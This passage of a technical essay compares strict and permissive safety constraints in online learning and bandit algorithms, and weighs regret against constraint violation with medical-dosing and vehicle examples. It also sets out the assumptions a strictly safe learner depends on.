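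*Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) measures the extra regret from a weaker constraint. Its learner picks two options per round and sees which one a user prefers, and its running total must stay above 95 per cent of what a baseline would have earned. With ten dimensions and 50 options, the constrained algorithm never fell below 99.1 per cent, and its regret was 1.39 times that of the same algorithm without the constraint. Always playing the baseline led to 3.5 times as much regret as the constrained algorithm. For another pair of algorithms, the extra regret was largest when the constraint was tight and disappeared when it was loose. Good rounds can offset bad ones under this constraint, so requiring every round to satisfy the constraint would probably add more regret.

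*Noise-Adaptive High-Probability Regret Bounds for Online Convex Optimization* (2026) varied the margin of a feasible point in a problem with five constraints. The average signed violation of a permissive algorithm was 10.19 with a margin of 0.05, 6.73 with a margin of 0.15, and zero from 0.3 upwards. The paper says this agrees with a bound proportional to one over the margin, although scaling the first figure by that rule gives about 3.4 at 0.15. Increasing the margin also moved the limit away from the actions the learner would otherwise choose. At 0.3 the learner gained nothing by approaching the limit, so the choice between the two guarantees hardly mattered.

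### Putting a price on violation

In the two-action example behind the √T/ρ lower bound, with ρ = 0.1 and 10,000 rounds, the strict learner has regret of 909 if the better action is exactly at the limit. If that action is instead slightly above the limit, a permissive learner that always plays it has a total violation of 100.

Suppose both cases are equally likely and harm is proportional to the excess. The strict learner's regret averages about 455, and the permissive learner's violation averages 50. The strict rule is then the better choice if a unit of violation does more harm than about 9 units of loss, which is close to 1/ρ.

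This calculation leaves out what the permissive learner gains by breaking the constraint. When the better action is above the limit, the permissive learner's total loss is 909 lower than the best feasible lottery's. If the designer counts this gain, the break-even penalty on violations doubles to about 18. A company might count extra revenue this way, but a hospital might not count extra benefit from an overdose.

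Harm need not be proportional to the excess. If every violating round does the same harm, however small the excess, the permissive learner does that harm in all 10,000 rounds of the unsafe case. The break-even harm is then only 0.09 per round. Harm might instead grow with the square of the excess, so that small excesses do almost none. The next table gives the break-even harm under each assumption, ignoring any gains from violation. Each row uses the pair of cases that is hardest for a run of that length, with an excess of 1/√T.

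| Rounds | Strict learner's regret | Break-even per unit of excess | Break-even per violating round | Break-even per squared unit of excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 909 | 9.1 | 0.091 | 909 |
| 1,000,000 | 9,901 | 9.9 | 0.0099 | 9,901 |
| 100,000,000 | 99,900 | 10.0 | 0.0010 | 99,900 |

The length of the run hardly matters when harm is proportional to the excess, but under other measures of harm it can determine which learner does better. If each violating round adds 0.05 in harm, the permissive learner does better over 10,000 rounds and the strict one over a million. If harm is proportional to the squared excess, allowing violation is eventually better at any fixed weight on harm, because the permissive learner's squared excesses total 1 in every row of the table while the strict learner's regret keeps growing.

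None of these break-even values applies if a single violation ends the process, as when a vehicle crashes. In the unsafe case, the permissive learner violates the constraint in the first round, so it never reaches the later rounds that would have lowered its average excess. A bound on total violation doesn't prevent this, however slowly the bound grows.

### A rule of thumb for the price

The two-action example assumes that the safe action is much worse than the best one. Gangrade and Saligrama's bounds show how the price changes when it is not. Define the gap as the difference in mean reward between the best feasible action and the known safe action. The main term of the regret bound for S-COLTS is

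(1 + gap/s) × d^(3/2)√T

up to logarithms, where s is the starting margin. They interpret the factor in brackets as the "price" of always being safe. For R-COLTS, regret and total violation are both of order d^(3/2)√T, with no such factor. Subtracting the regret bounds and dividing by the violation bound gives a break-even price of about gap/s per unit of violation.

This is only a rough guide because it compares upper bounds. To check it against three cases, the table gives the strict learner's regret divided by the permissive learner's violation.

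| Case | gap/s | Regret per unit of violation avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Two actions, 10,000 rounds | 10 | 9.1 |
| Running example, scaling learner and optimistic learner | 2 | 2.1 |
| Simulation with Safe-LTS and DOSLB | 4 | About 9 |

The rule works well for the two idealised cases but underestimates the regret of Safe-LTS by a factor of about two. It also shows why the stricter guarantee can add little regret. If a hospital's standard treatment is only 0.1 worse than the best one and has a margin of 0.1, the break-even price falls to about 1.

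A small starting margin need not permanently raise the extra regret per unit of violation avoided, because Zuo and Stradi's algorithm, MA-OPS, can find a safer baseline first. With s = 0.01, ρ = 0.1 and a gap of 1, their bounds imply about 19 units of extra regret per unit of violation avoided over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants. Over a million rounds, this falls to about 10 because the initial search matters less in a longer run.

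### Is a small excess harmless?

Chen and colleagues make the main practical case for tolerating a bounded total violation. They argue that drugs affect health on a continuous scale, engineered systems have wide safety factors, and individual outcomes already vary around any limit on a mean.

To test the argument about means on the running example, suppose each round is a patient, side-effect scores have a standard deviation of 1 around their mean, and a patient has a serious reaction if the score is more than 2 above the limit. Dosing 10,000 patients exactly at the limit would cause about 228 serious reactions. The optimistic learner would cause about 239, and the learner that scales its actions back would cause about 217.

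Permitting violation leads to about 22 more serious reactions, an increase of a tenth, and about 812 more units of reward. The strict rule is therefore the better choice if preventing one serious reaction is worth more than about 37 units, which is the full benefit of treating 74 patients at the best safe dose. Many hospitals would give up that much benefit to prevent one serious reaction. The calculation supports Chen and colleagues' claim that the added harm is small compared with the harm already present, but a small relative increase can still be unacceptable.

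The strict guarantee does not prevent serious reactions, and the cautious learner still causes 217 of them. If one such reaction would end the trial, a limit on the mean is the wrong constraint for either learner. The designer would have to limit the probability of a serious reaction directly, and probably set that limit very low.

Safety factors are a weaker argument for tolerating violations. Engineers include them to cover other uncertainties, such as defective materials or unusual loads, and a learner that uses part of the factor leaves less margin for those. The argument works best if the designer has set aside a specific amount of slack for learning. DOSLB's guarantee is then useful, because the violation beyond a tolerance ε grows only like log²T.

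Chen and colleagues accept frequent small excesses and a few large ones. The case against tolerance is strongest for the large ones. Stradi and colleagues reject signed violation, which lets safe rounds offset unsafe ones, because avoiding a collision does not repair an earlier crash. Their example shows why even one excess may be too many when the harm is irreversible. It does not alone rule out a bound on total violation, and their own SV-OPS algorithm permits a total of about √T.

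The choice therefore depends largely on how far the limit is from irreversible harm. If a car must stay at least 30 metres behind the one ahead and comes within 29 metres, it can slow down and restore the distance. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard constraints where one violation would be catastrophic, as with collisions, aircraft attitude limits and voltage limits in power systems. It considers soft constraints suitable for preferences, exploration in a simulator, and violations the system can recover from, such as going slightly too fast.

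Another objection is that the harm falls disproportionately on early patients. In the running example, the first 400 of 10,000 patients (4 per cent) receive about 18 per cent of the optimistic learner's total violation. Wei and colleagues defend early risk-taking because it makes later episodes safer. That is a good argument when whoever takes the early risk also gets the later benefit, as when a firm tests its own equipment. It is less convincing when the benefit goes to later patients, because the early ones might reasonably refuse to take the risk for them.

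### What a strict learner needs

The strict guarantee is only as good as its assumptions, and a designer has to check four of them.

**A known safe action.** Bollini and colleagues note that the first rounds are the most critical. Stradi and colleagues say that applications often have a "do-nothing" policy that violates no constraint. This is plausible for a company that can choose not to send notifications, but an aircraft in flight cannot safely do nothing.

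Safety may also depend on context that changes from round to round, such as a patient's age or other medicines. Gangrade and Saligrama consider it unrealistic to expect one action to be safe, with a large margin, in every context. A safe policy that adapts to the context is more plausible, but its margin also varies, so the learner may not know how far it can move from the safe action in a new context. If contexts come from a fixed distribution, the learner can estimate the margin from earlier ones. Gangrade and Saligrama leave the general case as an open problem.

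**An adequate margin.** If an action is known to be safe but its safety margin is unknown, the learner must estimate the margin before relying on it. S-COLTS does this by repeating the safe action until its lower estimate of the margin is at least half its upper estimate. With one constraint, noise of standard deviation 1 and δ = 0.1, this takes about 600 rounds for a margin of 0.5 and about 17,000 for a margin of 0.1. In each of those rounds, the learner loses the difference in reward between the best action and the safe one. When the safe action is an existing treatment or policy, good records of it can therefore save thousands of rounds.

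The stricter guarantee requires a correct model, because the error bars assume that the constraint has the form the learner expects. Suppose the true constraint value in the running example is x² instead of ax. The best feasible action is still x = 1/2. A learner that explores only at x = 1/4 gets an average reading of 1/16 and estimates a as 1/4. If its error bar on a is 0.05, it treats every action up to 0.25/0.3 ≈ 0.83 as certain to be safe. The true constraint value at x = 0.83 is 0.69, almost three times the limit.

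More data at x = 1/4 would only make the learner more confident in the wrong answer. Increasing x gradually and checking the predictions after each step could reveal the error before the excess became large. The review of safe reinforcement learning lists accurate models and a willingness to accept conservative behaviour among the requirements for hard constraints.

Let δ be the acceptable probability that the guarantee fails. Suppose a failure ends the process and forfeits up to 10,000 rounds worth 1 each. The expected loss is then at most 500 with δ = 0.05 and at most 1 with δ = 0.0001, and the smaller δ makes the error bars only about 30 per cent wider. A small δ is therefore usually worth choosing when violations are catastrophic.

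Actual failures may be much rarer than δ allows. Gangrade and Saligrama ran S-COLTS and Safe-LTS 100 times each with δ = 0.1 and saw no violation in any of the ten million rounds. They suggest that designers could relax δ in practice. But their simulations used a model that was correct by construction, so the result doesn't show how often a wrong model would cause a violation.

### Permissive learning before strict use

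A designer can sometimes separate learning from use. The review recommends soft constraints during training and a hard filter during operation. The filter replaces any proposed action that might take the system out of its safe region. This makes sense if training takes place in a simulator, where violations harm nobody, and if the simulator is accurate enough for the filter to rely on what the system learned there.

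The review also describes a filter that enforces the hard limit whenever some available action satisfies it. If none does, the filter permits a violation but applies a penalty that depends on the system's state. A strictly hard filter would have no valid action in that situation, so even a system meant never to violate its limits needs a fallback like this.

A learner in the real world can also allow violations at first. Chen and colleagues asked whether a learner could gather information quickly through optimistic play, then make up for the violations by playing cautiously. CV-OPS, which Stradi and colleagues published later, similarly confines its violations to an initial search for a safe policy. Later caution does not undo the harm from early violations, so this approach suits systems that can recover from them but have no known safe policy to start from.
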